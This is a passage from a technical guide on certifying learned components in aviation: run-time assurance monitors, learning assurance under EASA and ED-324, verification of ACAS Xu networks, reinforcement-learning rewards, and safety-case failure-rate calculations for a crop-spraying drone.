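The same partners later worked on a Boeing network that plans a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and receives eight numbers, such as the two aircraft's speeds and headings and the distance between them. The team trained it for about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying.

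The network trained on a simplified, flat model of the aircraft with cautious limits. For example, the model could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second, although the real aircraft, a Cessna 208, can turn at 5. The network's commands move the simulated aircraft, and the system turns the resulting path into waypoints for the existing autopilot. The system produces a complete route lasting up to 400 seconds in less than 60 milliseconds.

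This arrangement helps the monitor, because it can check the whole route before the aircraft starts to fly it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows how the Collins system does this:

1. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route.
2. The RTA system predicts the other aircraft's path.
3. It predicts the Cessna's path along each proposed route.
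4. It checks whether each route keeps the two aircraft far enough apart.
5. It selects a route, and the aircraft's flight software follows it.

The monitor doesn't need information about how the network computed its route. In this respect the network resembles a learned controller more than a perception system, since the other aircraft reports its own position by radio. But if that report is false, the network, the backup and the monitor may all use the same wrong position.

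Without RTA, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 random simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues considered the 2% failure rate too high for the network to work without a safety layer. They assumed an intruder that never reacts or changes its plans, and perfect knowledge of both aircraft.

Multiplying this failure rate by the backup's would understate the combined rate, because in most of the failed encounters the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Suppose that was true of 150 out of 200 failures. A backup planner could then rescue at most 50, which leaves a failure rate of at least 1.5%. If the backup also failed 2% of the time, multiplying the rates as though the failures were independent would give only 0.04%. The company therefore has to measure how often the backup succeeds in the encounters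 where the network fails, and look for ways to start avoiding traffic earlier.

The team flew the system in a full-scale demonstration near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer describes using RTA in a flight demonstration to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviour. Such a guarantee can cover only behaviour that the monitor checks, and only while its assumptions about traffic hold. The Collins demonstrations covered different encounter geometries, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network, but Cofer gives no success rate for them.

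The Boeing network also had a fault, which engineers found using a mathematical verification tool. As they expected, the network always turned away from an aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction, but in some cases it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This fault was not apparent from the 98% success rate. The RTA system could still catch it if the backup had a safe route at that distance.

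Developers now have alternatives that do not depend on a neural network. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reviews the route to regulatory acceptance, which both the long-established TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, have completed. ACAS X chooses its advice from tables that its developers calculated in advance. *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* (Sampson, 2026) reports FAA-funded flights, in and around airports, of a system based on ACAS X. A company with a learned planner could consider using such a system as a backup or in place of the network.

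### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check the network's inputs. The taxiing network trained only on morning images was unreliable in the afternoon, so a warning about unfamiliar images would have been useful. Engineers call such images "out of distribution", meaning that they differ from the training data.

One method Cofer lists is Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection (SCOD). Before flight, the developer works out which changes to the network's weights would hardly affect its outputs on the training images. In flight, the method estimates how much those same changes would affect the output for the new image. If the effect is large, the training data did little to determine that output, and the system should rely on it less.

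A detector that recognises unfamiliar images perfectly can still raise false alarms and miss dangerous errors, because the network may process an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. For example, a new type of taxiway light may not affect the network's centreline estimate, while an ordinary-looking patch of repaired concrete may make it wrong.

False alarms are also hard to filter out. Waiting for several alarms in a row may not help, because successive images of the same scene are very similar.

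In the Collins taxiing design, conventional monitors decided when to slow or stop the aircraft, and the confidence monitor only helped decide when the aircraft could return to normal speed. If the confidence monitor wrongly accepts an image, the conventional monitors can intervene again. If it wrongly rejects one, the aircraft stays slow for longer. The safety case therefore does not have to rely on the confidence monitor, but it also cannot claim protection against an error that only that monitor would detect.

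### When the monitor depends on what it checks

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, accept that there is compelling evidence for RTA in aviation, but argue that learned components undermine some of its assumptions. Their objection starts with the ordinary software around a network, which may correct an image's lens distortion, resize it and adjust its brightness before the network receives it. Designers may want to send the same processed image to the monitor to save computing power.

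Suppose an airliner's network is at design assurance level C and its monitor is at level A. If the company developed the image-processing program with the network, the program is also at level C. An error in that program that shifts every image to the left could then give the network and the monitor the same wrong centreline, so the monitor would not intervene.

The company can raise the image-processing program to level A, which costs more, or give the monitor its own processing. If it does neither, a level A monitor depends on level C software, and the argument for the monitor's higher level fails. In F3269, the separate processing can go in the input manager. Fenn and colleagues likewise suggest a separate input function at the monitor's level, with only routine steps such as scaling left to the network's software. But the monitor and the network may then use slightly different versions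 of the image, or images from different moments, and can disagree even when neither is wrong.

Many detectors of unfamiliar images are themselves learned. If a level A monitor includes a learned detector, the company has to assure a learned component at level A, which is the task it adopted RTA to avoid. Fenn and colleagues say formal verification may be feasible for learned decision logic with a precise specification, but it is hard to specify precisely what makes an image unlike the training images.

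They also describe three conditions that current practice imposes when the protection is at level A, in addition to the usual minimum of level C for the learned function. The applicant may claim the reduction from A to C only once in the whole design. The protection must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions. No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail. Separation can in principle meet the last condition, but Fenn and colleagues doubt whether the others are feasible.

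The objection is strongest for vision at level A. A monitor that compares satellite positions with a fence doesn't need the network's image processing or a learned detector. The problem is also easier for a small drone at level D, because the network and its monitor may need the same level of assurance. But a lower level does not make the monitor better at recognising people, and the company still has to show that the monitor detects enough of the network's mistakes.

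### Three replies and their costs

The most direct solution is to add an independent sensor. It can measure the same thing as the network, as satellite navigation does on the taxiway, or detect conditions that make the network unreliable, such as low light. The extra sensor adds cost, weight and power. To monitor the conditions, the company also has to know which ones matter, and Fenn and colleagues say it must establish this as rigorously as the monitor's assurance level requires.

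One counterargument is that a system's main perception will always have better resources than its monitors, so the monitors should use the same sensors to build a model of the surroundings. This could improve the monitors' view, but a fault in a shared camera would affect both the monitors and the main perception.

The extra sensor can also limit the network's usefulness. If an airline wants camera-guided taxiing because satellite signals are unreliable near the terminal, a monitor that needs those signals cannot reliably cover the network there. Inertial sensors can fill short gaps. With the error of 0.01 metres per second squared used above, their position error would stay within 1 metre for about 14 seconds. For a longer gap, the aircraft would need another independent sensor or have to stop.

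Simpler checks require fewer resources but detect fewer errors. For example, a monitor can reject a centreline that jumps by 3 metres between images a tenth of a second apart, but it would accept one that drifts steadily in the wrong direction. Another check replaces an uncertain answer with a safe worst-case value, such as the lowest friction a runway could have. This makes the aircraft more cautious, and helps only if the network's estimate of its own uncertainty is reliable, because a wrong answer given with high confidence would pass the check.

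Fenn and colleagues discuss a similar method for object detection, from research on cars. A network draws a box around each object, and a conventional program enlarges the box by an amount calculated to include the whole object. For a drone choosing a landing spot, this could correct a box that covers only a person's legs. If the network misses the person altogether, there is no box to enlarge, so the most dangerous error requires another form of protection.

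Restricting the operation avoids some of the problem. A company could allow camera-guided taxiing only in daylight, at low speed and on taxiways it has already mapped. A clock, a speed sensor and a position check can enforce much of this. These checks cannot detect a new shadow or a puddle that hides the centreline, so the company still has to show that the network copes with the conditions that can occur within those limits.

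The company could have the crop drone land on a fenced pad at the edge of the field instead of relying on a network to find ground clear of people. The monitor would need the drone's position and a signal that the gate is shut, both of which are easier to assure than a claim about a camera image. But the farmer would have to build the pad, and it would not help a drone that loses power at the other end of the field.

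## Assuring the learned component itself

A drone that loses power at the far end of the field cannot reach its fenced pad. It has to choose a landing spot from camera images in the few seconds before it comes down, and RTA can do little to help. A safety case needs evidence about the network itself in situations such as these:

- **No safe fallback:** A recovery function that simply landed straight ahead might hit someone whom the network would have avoided.
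- **No independent check:** A monitor that rejects spots with people on them has to recognise people, which is the network's own task.
- **Too many takeovers:** If the monitor overrules the network every few landings, the drone may need a more reliable backup than the company can build.

The usual way to produce this evidence is learning assurance. Developers look for and correct errors in the data and training, then show that the network performs well enough on new inputs. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA's concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and training and ends with a verified model. The second covers converting that model into aircraft software or hardware and ends with another verification.

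The draft of ED-324/ARP6983, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, has the same structure. The table pairs each step with the closest process in the draft.

| Step | What EASA asks for in Issue 02 | Closest process in the draft ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational design domain | Parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other | Requirements and architecture |
| Set data requirements | Rules on origin, accuracy, labels and independence | Data management |
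| Show that the data are complete and representative | Coverage of the domain and statistical comparisons | Data management, then verification |
| Train | Recorded settings and results, and repeatable training | Model design |
| Verify the model | Performance, stability, robustness and a bound on generalisation | Verification |
| Implement and verify again | The same test data on the converted model, then tests with real sensors | Implementation under DO-178C or DO-254 |

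ED-324 applies these processes to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. The program that resizes the drone's camera images would therefore be part of the constituent, and the company would have to include it in the evidence.

### From the conditions of use to the data

The crop drone may fly from sunrise to sunset at up to 120 metres, but its landing network needs a narrower and more detailed operational design domain. The company might specify heights of 5 to 60 metres, a sun elevation of at least 10 degrees, and limits on image brightness and blur. Some limits depend on others. For example, the camera needs a longer exposure in dim light, so the same vibration causes more blur and the company may have to restrict the drone's speed. EASA expects specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review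 these choices.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for deriving such a domain. The researchers tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks and produced a more detailed domain than earlier ones for the same task. The added detail gives testers more to check but does not prove that the list of conditions is complete.

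The domain leads to requirements on the data, including the source of each image, its resolution and how people label it. Labels need particular care because if one person marks a farm worker half hidden by a hedge and another does not, the network learns from contradictory examples. Wrong labels also limit what a test can show, since a perfect network will appear to be wrong 1% of the time if 1% of the labels in the test set are wrong.

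The company divides the images into a training set for teaching the network, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set that it doesn't use until the end. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two, although it also suggests that some overlap could be acceptable at low criticality. Even the strict rule is too weak for video, because two frames taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart are separate data points but almost the same picture. The company should therefore assign whole flights to each set instead of individual frames.

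A complete data set covers the whole domain. One way to check this is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the images in every combination. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million, and a small company cannot photograph people in all of them. To evaluate the trained model, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which is only 1,125 combinations here. The tests would include low sun with wet ground, and wet ground with a person lying down, but perhaps never all three at once.

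A representative data set contains each condition about as often as the drone will meet it. This can conflict with completeness, because a set with equal numbers of images for every condition overrepresents rare ones such as fog. The company can handle this by reporting the error rate for each condition and weighting each rate by how often it expects that condition in service. Statistical tests can compare the heights or brightness levels in the data with flight records. Backgrounds are harder to compare, because nobody can list everything a field might contain.

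EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for these steps. In *MLEAP* (May 2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported trials on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions. They identified more than 15 factors that affect data completeness and representativeness, but no method they tested could isolate any of them. The methods helped to organise an assessment, but experts still had to interpret the results. They recommend using the domain to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. Even if an applicant follows this advice, the claim that the data are complete will still depend partly on judgement.

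### Training that someone could repeat

Before training starts, the company records the type of network, the training procedure, the error measure that training will minimise and the results it expects. EASA also wants confirmation that the network cannot keep learning in service. The company has to qualify its training software only if it claims credit for that software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely on the software as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model.

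EASA also asks how sensitive the training is to small changes. The team can replace some images, introduce a few labelling errors or change the random starting weights, then retrain. If ten runs produce error rates between 0.9% and 1.1%, the procedure is stable. If the rates range from 1% to 6%, the best network may have scored well by chance, and another trained the same way could be much worse.

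### How far a test result reaches

The team then verifies the chosen model by measuring its performance on the test set, adding disturbances such as sensor noise, and trying adverse conditions, including images from outside the domain. The FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Much of EASA's verification would also provide evidence for these.

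The main question is whether the model generalises, meaning that it performs as well on new inputs as on those the team has already tried. EASA asks applicants for a numerical bound on the difference. One example it gives comes from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

The gap is the difference between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in service. Here, n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is. A family with a VC dimension of 10 can reproduce every possible yes-or-no labelling of some set of 10 examples.

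For a simple family with d = 10, 100,000 examples are enough to show with 95% confidence that the gap is below 3.2 percentage points. For a flexible family with d = 1,000,000, ten million examples only limit the gap to 55 points, which is useless for a safety case. Reaching 3.2 points would take nearly ten billion examples. Galibert and colleagues found a similar pattern with the bounds they tried, which were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones.

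The alternative is to use the test set, because a bound based on it does not depend on the size of the network. A standard inequality gives:

error in service ≤ error on the test set + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

Here n is the number of test examples. If the landing network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images, its measured error rate is 1%. The second term is 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the error rate in service should be no more than 2.2%. Halving the second term takes four times as many images.

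The calculation assumes that the test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in service. Neither assumption is easy to satisfy. At 25 frames a second, 10,000 images amount to less than seven minutes of video. If they come from 100 short clips, and the network tends to be right or wrong for a whole clip, n is closer to 100 than to 10,000 and the margin grows from 1.2 points to about 12.

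The bound also assumes that images in service come from the same distribution as the test images, and a change of season can break that assumption. Suppose the 10,000 test images consist of 9,000 in daylight, with 45 errors (0.5%), and 1,000 at dusk, with 55 errors (5.5%). If half of the winter landings take place at dusk, the overall error rate rises to 3%. This exceeds the 2.2% bound, even though the network has not changed and the bound was calculated correctly.

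Reusing the test set also weakens the result. If the team sees the errors, improves the training data and tests again on the same images, it gradually fits the network to the test. EASA warns that the team may then need a new, independent test set, which can be expensive for a small company.

The company also has to convert errors per image into accidents per hour. Suppose each landing depends on one decision and the drone lands twice an hour. To keep wrong decisions below 10⁻³ per hour, the rate associated with level D, the network can be wrong in at most one landing in 2,000. About 6,000 independent, error-free test landings would support that figure with 95% confidence. The 10⁻⁵ per hour associated with level C on large aeroplanes would require about 600,000.

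### What a mathematical proof covers

Testing samples the possible inputs, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a region. To see how, take a "network" with one input x, two neurons and this output:

s = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The task is to prove that s is never negative when x is between 0 and 3. A quick method tracks the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 2, so the method can only show that s lies between −2 and 6. This doesn't prove the claim, because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x. Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on, does prove it. Below 1, s lies between 0 and 2. Above 1, the first term is at least 2 and the second at most 2, so s is at least 0. The claim holds for all infinitely many values in the range.

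Verification tools combine range tracking, which is fast but can fail to prove a property that is true, with splitting, which is exact but can take too long. A network with 300 neurons of this type has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns, so a tool has to avoid examining most of them.

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its advice comes from lookup tables of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables in about three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked these networks with a tool called Reluplex, which searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input it covers.

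One property was that the networks should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another property was that, with plenty of vertical separation and a previous advisory to turn weakly left, the network should either continue that advisory or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample in which the network did neither. The tool also ran out of time on some questions, which left those properties undecided.

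A proof of this kind covers one property in one region, and somebody has to choose properties that matter. It assumes correct inputs, so a wrong distance from a sensor can still lead to wrong advice. It also covers one decision at a time, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the next inputs. The proof therefore does not show that the drone will avoid a collision. Galibert and colleagues describe reachability methods that combine the network with a model of the aircraft's motion and follow both over time. These methods overestimate where the aircraft could go, which keeps the result safe but may make it too imprecise to prove separation.

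### Keeping the tables where the proof fails

In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design for ACAS Xu that uses partial proofs. The designers divide the possible encounters into small regions and try to prove that the network's advice in each one agrees with what the tables allow. In flight, the system uses the network in regions where the proof succeeded and the original table elsewhere.

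This resembles RTA, with the tables as the recovery function, but the designers decide before flight whether to use the network or the table in each region. The monitor only has to identify the region, not evaluate the network's output. However, the aircraft still needs memory for the tables. If the regions were equal in size and the proof failed in 5% of them, it would have to carry about 100 megabytes of a two-gigabyte table, many times the size of the networks.

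ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case, because its tables specify the right answer and its network has few inputs. The landing network has many inputs, and no table lists which images contain people, so there are no reference answers to prove the network against or to fall back on.

The number of inputs and the width of the input region being checked limit formal verification as much as the size of the network does. In 2022 an international competition for verification tools included an image-recognition network with about 138 million weights, some 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network, but the tools were asked to check only very small changes to particular photographs. Such a proof can show that slight noise in one picture of a field would not change the network's answer, but it does not cover pictures of other fields.

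MLEAP reached a similar conclusion two years later. Most of the robustness properties that tools could verify were local, with exceptions for models with few inputs, and most of the tools were still academic. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining formal methods with statistical tests. For the landing network, this could mean proving stability around a few hundred difficult images and relying on the test set for everything else.

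The ACAS Xu examples MLEAP used were unbalanced, with some kinds of advice much more common than others. Correct answers were easy to get, but neither of the two remedies the team tried for the imbalance clearly improved generalisation.

### Moving the network to the aircraft computer

The trained model usually needs changes before it can run on the aircraft. Engineers remove the parts used only for training, convert the file to another format, and may round the weights to save memory. EASA asks them to identify each change, assess its effect, and repeat the performance tests on the converted model.

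Rounding the model's weights can change which images it gets wrong without changing its error rate. Suppose rounding corrects 30 wrong answers in the 10,000 test images and makes 30 right answers wrong. The error rate is still 1%, but if all the new errors involve people at dusk, the drone has become more dangerous. The company should compare the two versions image by image. A formal proof about the original weights may also not hold for the rounded ones, so the company has to repeat the proof or show that the rounding is too small to affect it.

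Existing guidance covers conventional chips, but EASA says graphics processors, which developers often use for neural networks, will need their own guidance because their timing and internal interactions are hard to analyse. A small network on a conventional chip may be easier to approve, even if it is slightly less accurate.

The ED-324 committee leaves DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged for this stage. Before using these standards, the developer has to ensure that the planned hardware and software will preserve the model's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that confirming this requires a test of the integrated system, because checking individual items of software or hardware is not enough. EASA similarly asks for tests on the target computer and then with the real sensors connected. A camera that produces slightly darker images than the one used for training could change the results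 even if every line of code is correct.

In their August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network that misjudges one image in a hundred can still be correct in this sense if its requirement permits that error rate. The safety assessment must show that the aircraft can tolerate those errors, and it must account for how they are distributed, because an aircraft may tolerate a hundred isolated errors but not a hundred consecutive ones.

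### What reinforcement learning adds

Everything so far assumes supervised learning, where the correct answers exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the network has no such answers and instead learns to increase a numerical reward in a simulator.

The reward therefore serves partly as a requirement, and a small mistake in it can produce a dangerous network. Suppose the crop drone earns 1 point for every metre of crop it surveys and loses 100 for crossing the fence. If a wide turn outside the fence saves enough battery to survey another 150 metres, crossing brings a net gain of 50 points, and training will favour it. A penalty of 10,000 points removes this incentive, but the network may then learn to avoid the outer rows entirely. A reviewer should check the reward for incentives like these and test whether they have shaped the trained network's behaviour.

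The simulator partly replaces training data, so its errors become training errors. If it contains only steady winds, the network may learn to fly close to the fence because no gust ever pushed the aircraft across. Tests in the same simulator can miss this mistake. Thirty thousand simulated flights without a crossing show with 95% confidence that the crossing rate is below one in 10,000 flights, but only in the simulator. The team needs real flights to check the simulated winds, delays and turns. It can also train with cautious assumptions, as the developers of Boeing's route-planning network did.

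A fixed test set also fits poorly, because the network's own actions determine which situations it meets. Flights recorded with a version that always turned back 100 metres from the fence contain no information about the last 20 metres. If the next version flies closer, the old recordings no longer represent its inputs, even if the field and the weather are the same.

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, of Delft University of Technology, conclude that the existing rules offer no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning in air transport, and they propose certification requirements. EASA's proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

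Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper goes further. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the opening chapters, says learning assurance would cover training scenarios as well as data. Developers would have to show that the scenarios are correct, complete and representative, and that the model can handle situations it has not encountered before. For the crop drone, a scenario might combine a field, a wind, a starting position and a sensor fault. The company could divide these into ranges and count the combinations, as it did with images, but it would also have to show that the simulator reproduces each one realistically.

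The first issue of ED-324 will leave out reinforcement learning, which the committee plans to include in the second. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives no reason for the separate gap analysis due in 2027, but reinforcement learning differs enough from what the draft covers to explain it. The draft's data process organises examples into training, validation and test sets, whereas reinforcement learning generates its examples during training and has no labels to check. The committee would need to decide how to validate a reward and how much credit to give evidence from a simulator.

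A company could try to avoid the gap by recording the decisions of a network trained by reinforcement learning and using them as labels to train a second network. The second network would learn by supervised learning from a fixed data set that the company could examine, but the labels would be no better than the first network's decisions. If the first network cut across the fence to save battery, the second would learn to do the same, and a test against those labels would count those crossings as correct.

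## Writing and testing the safety case

A safety case needs an argument that connects the evidence about the network, the monitor and the recovery function to a claim about the whole aircraft. One example is the fixed-wing drone from the geofence calculation, which flies at 30 metres per second and has its trigger threshold 185 metres inside the fence. The company wants to show that, in winds of up to 5 metres per second, the drone crosses its fence less than once in 10,000 flight hours. The ALAADy project used the same target for flights next to sensitive areas.

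### The argument from the top down

In outline, the case looks like this:

- **Top claim:** In winds of up to 5 metres per second, the drone crosses its fence less than once in 10,000 flight hours.
- **Strategy:** Argue that the proven parts turn the drone back in time, whatever the network commands.
- **Supporting claims:**
  1. The bounds are right.
  2. The monitor detects trouble in time.
  3. The recovery works throughout the coverage.
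  4. The switch works.
  5. The network and its protection fail independently.
  6. The drone stays inside the coverage.

The top claim contains a rate, so the case also needs a calculation that combines how often the network misbehaves with how often the protection fails.

John Schierman's group constructed a safety case argument for RTA in 2015 and also defined three nested regions that help to organise such a case. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) describes these regions. The table applies them to the drone flying straight at the fence with a tailwind.

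| Region | What is true there | Distance from the fence | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | The aircraft is safe. | More than 0 m | The bounds are right. |
| Type II | The backup can still keep the aircraft in Type I. | At least 175 m | The recovery works. |
| Type III | The main controller cannot leave Type II between two of the monitor's checks. | At least 185 m | The monitor detects trouble in time. |

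The 175 metres allow for the turn, the roll into it, the response of the switch and the recovery function, and the position error. The 185 metres also include the 10 metres the drone covers in the 0.3 seconds before the monitor reacts to a new position. A wider turn would therefore change both figures, while a monitor slower than the company assumed would change only the 185 metres.

An aircraft has several levels of control, and a recovery at one level relies on the levels below it. In *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, Schierman, DeVore and Richards connect the levels with assume-guarantee contracts, which state the conditions each level needs and the performance it delivers under them. The monitor checks these contracts in flight. For example, the turn-back function assumes that the drone can roll into its turn in 1.4 seconds. If the inner control loop has its own RTA and has switched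 to a backup that takes 2 seconds, the drone covers another 21 metres before the turn. A threshold at 185 metres then no longer guarantees that the drone stays inside the fence. The group had not yet defined a contract for mission planning, where decisions are discrete and harder to combine with physical limits.

### What a pilot contributes to the argument

*Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) outlines a safety case for a cheap autopilot in a light aeroplane, where the human pilot is the recovery function. The table compares the paper's four arguments with what a drone without a pilot would need.

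| Argument for the aeroplane | Evidence | What the drone needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety. | The pilot's training and certificate | Proven functions and operating limits for each of the pilot's tasks |
| The autopilot works only under the pilot's authority. | Assurance that only the pilot can engage it and that the pilot can disengage it at any time | A monitor that can remove the network from control without a radio link |
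| The autopilot cannot operate in an unsafe region. | A defined safe region, and a monitor that disengages the autopilot outside it | The same, plus a recovery function that can take over there |
| The autopilot cannot cause a loss of control. | A monitor that acts early enough, and a pilot with the skill and time to respond | A recovery function that works from every state at the threshold |

Hook and colleagues present these arguments as examples and leave a complete case to later work. Their goal is also easier, because they only need to show that the new system does not reduce confidence in an existing aeroplane. That aeroplane has a safety record without the autopilot, and its pilot can fly it by hand. The drone has no such baseline, so its case needs an absolute figure.

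A safety case can also contain a hidden assumption about the pilot's skill. In Peterson and colleagues' study of an air taxi, the backup is a mode with less automation, which the company considers safe because its first pilots will be highly trained. The company expects to hire pilots with minimal training later, and the backup would then no longer support the original safety claim, even if the software had not changed.

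### The evidence for each claim and how to attack it

To show that the bounds are right, the company needs to survey the field's edges, estimate the map error and analyze what the drone could hit. A reviewer would look for harm the drone can do without crossing the fence. For example, if a public footpath runs through the field, the drone could hit a walker even when every part of the RTA system works. The company would have to close the path during flights, add a bound around it, or admit that the top claim covers only part of the danger.

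The evidence for the monitor includes proofs or reviews of the code, simulated flights in which a hostile program replaces the network, and measured delays. The reviewer should ask for the longest delay, not the average. If an overloaded processor makes the monitor take 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the drone travels another 14 metres and could cross the fence by that much.

Peterson and colleagues turn a list of objectives by Alwyn Goodloe of NASA into eight goals for a safety case. Six concern the monitor's specification and software, such as deriving its requirements from validated system requirements and ensuring that it can observe every variable it needs. The other two are that the monitor shares no common failure with the main controller and does not make either controller less safe. A company could meet all eight without any evidence that the recovery works. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022)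 add that monitoring is effective only if the aircraft can act on what the monitor detects.

The recovery claim needs reachability calculations, simulations that start at the edges of the coverage, and flight tests that confirm the turn radius and roll rate. A reviewer would look for a starting state that the tests left out, and speed is a good place to begin because an aeroplane needs more lift in a banked turn. In a level turn at 45 degrees, the stall speed rises by 19%, so a drone that stalls at 22 metres per second in straight flight stalls at about 26 in the turn. If the network has let the speed fall to 25 before the drone crosses the threshold, the recovery turn will stall it. The company would need to add a minimum speed as another bound, with a threshold above it.

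The switch has so few states that the company can test every change of source. To choose faults, testers can use five guidewords from SHARD, a method that Fenn and colleagues describe. For a selection message, the guidewords are omission (the message never arrives), commission (it arrives when nobody sent it), early, late and value (it names the wrong source). The reviewer could also ask what happens if the switch loses power for a tenth of a second and restarts. If it restarts with the network selected, a brief electrical fault during a recovery would return control to the network before the recovery is complete.

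To show that the monitor is independent of the network, the safety case needs wiring diagrams, a list of the parts they share, and tests that disable each shared part. The reviewer would trace the inputs of both back to any common source, perhaps a battery, a clock or a satellite receiver. One engineer can also make both fail by misreading the map and entering the same wrong boundary for each. Running them on separate computers would not protect against this error.

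To show that the drone stays inside the coverage, the company can offer its operating rules, wind measurements and tests of the function that ends the flight when a limit is near. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the conditions developers assumed for the monitor and the backup match those in actual operation. A reviewer might ask what happens after the wind exceeds the limit but before the drone lands. At 8 metres per second, a recovery needs about 207 metres, so a drone still on its way home could go 22 metres past the fence.

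### How often the drone would cross the fence

Suppose the network steers the drone towards the fence once in 1,000 flight hours. The company would support this figure with its learning evidence and with flights in which it counts interventions. Suppose also that the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. The drone then crosses the fence at a rate of:

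1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the protection is no more likely to fail when the network misbehaves than at other times. To allow for common causes, let λ be the rate of misbehaviour, p the chance that the protection fails for its own reasons, and β the share of misbehaviours whose cause also disables the protection:

crossing rate = λ × [β + (1 − β)p]

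| Share of misbehaviours that also blind the monitor (β) | One crossing in about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million hours |
| 0.01% | 5 million hours |
| 0.1% | 910,000 hours |
| 1% | 99,000 hours |
| 10% | 10,000 hours |

With β at 1%, the drone crosses the fence about 100 times as often as calculated by simple multiplication. A better monitor would hardly help, because making the protection ten times as reliable against its own failures would only lengthen the interval between crossings from 99,000 hours to just under 100,000. The company would gain far more from a second satellite receiver or a separate power supply.

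The drone would still meet its target of one crossing in 10,000 hours, but not the rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour that the FAA associates with catastrophic failures on light single-engined aeroplanes. Meeting that rate would require β to be below about 0.09%.

β is easy to underestimate because it is a share of misbehaviours, not of flight hours. A satellite receiver may give a wrong position only once in 2,000 hours. But if the network misbehaves once in 1,000 hours and half of those cases start with a wrong position, a monitor that uses the same receiver would miss half of the misbehaviours. The drone would then cross the fence about once in 2,000 hours, five times as often as its target allows.

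Silent failures can also account for most of p. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails without warning once in 10,000 hours, and a test before every one-hour flight reveals any such failure. A failure then goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, so the chance that the monitor has failed when the drone needs it is 0.5/10,000, or one in 20,000. This uses half of the permitted failures. If the company tests the monitor only every 100 hours, the chance rises to one in 200, and the drone crosses the fence about once in 200,000 hours even without any common-cause failures.

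Diagrams of protective layers can hide these dependencies. A bow-tie diagram has a dangerous event in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers drawn between them. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case* (2022) describes how Denney and Pai used such diagrams in the safety case for small drones flying beyond their operators' sight, and added structured arguments that link each claim to its evidence. For the crossing, the barriers might be the RTA system and a parachute. The diagram shows them as separate boxes even if one battery powers both, so the company has to address the battery in the argument behind each box.

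The calculation also covers only the failures included in it. An operator who loads last year's field boundary could send a faultless drone over a neighbour's garden. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a briefing on air taxis and similar aircraft, distinguishes the safety target for a design from the target for its operation, which also depends on maintenance, weather and human error. The briefing also warns against overstating the risk by combining several cautious estimates. If the company triples its estimates of the misbehaviour rate, the protection's failure rate and the chance of hitting someone, its risk estimate becomes 27 times higher. A reviewer should be able to see the best estimate and the allowance for uncertainty separately.

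### Recoveries that nobody needed

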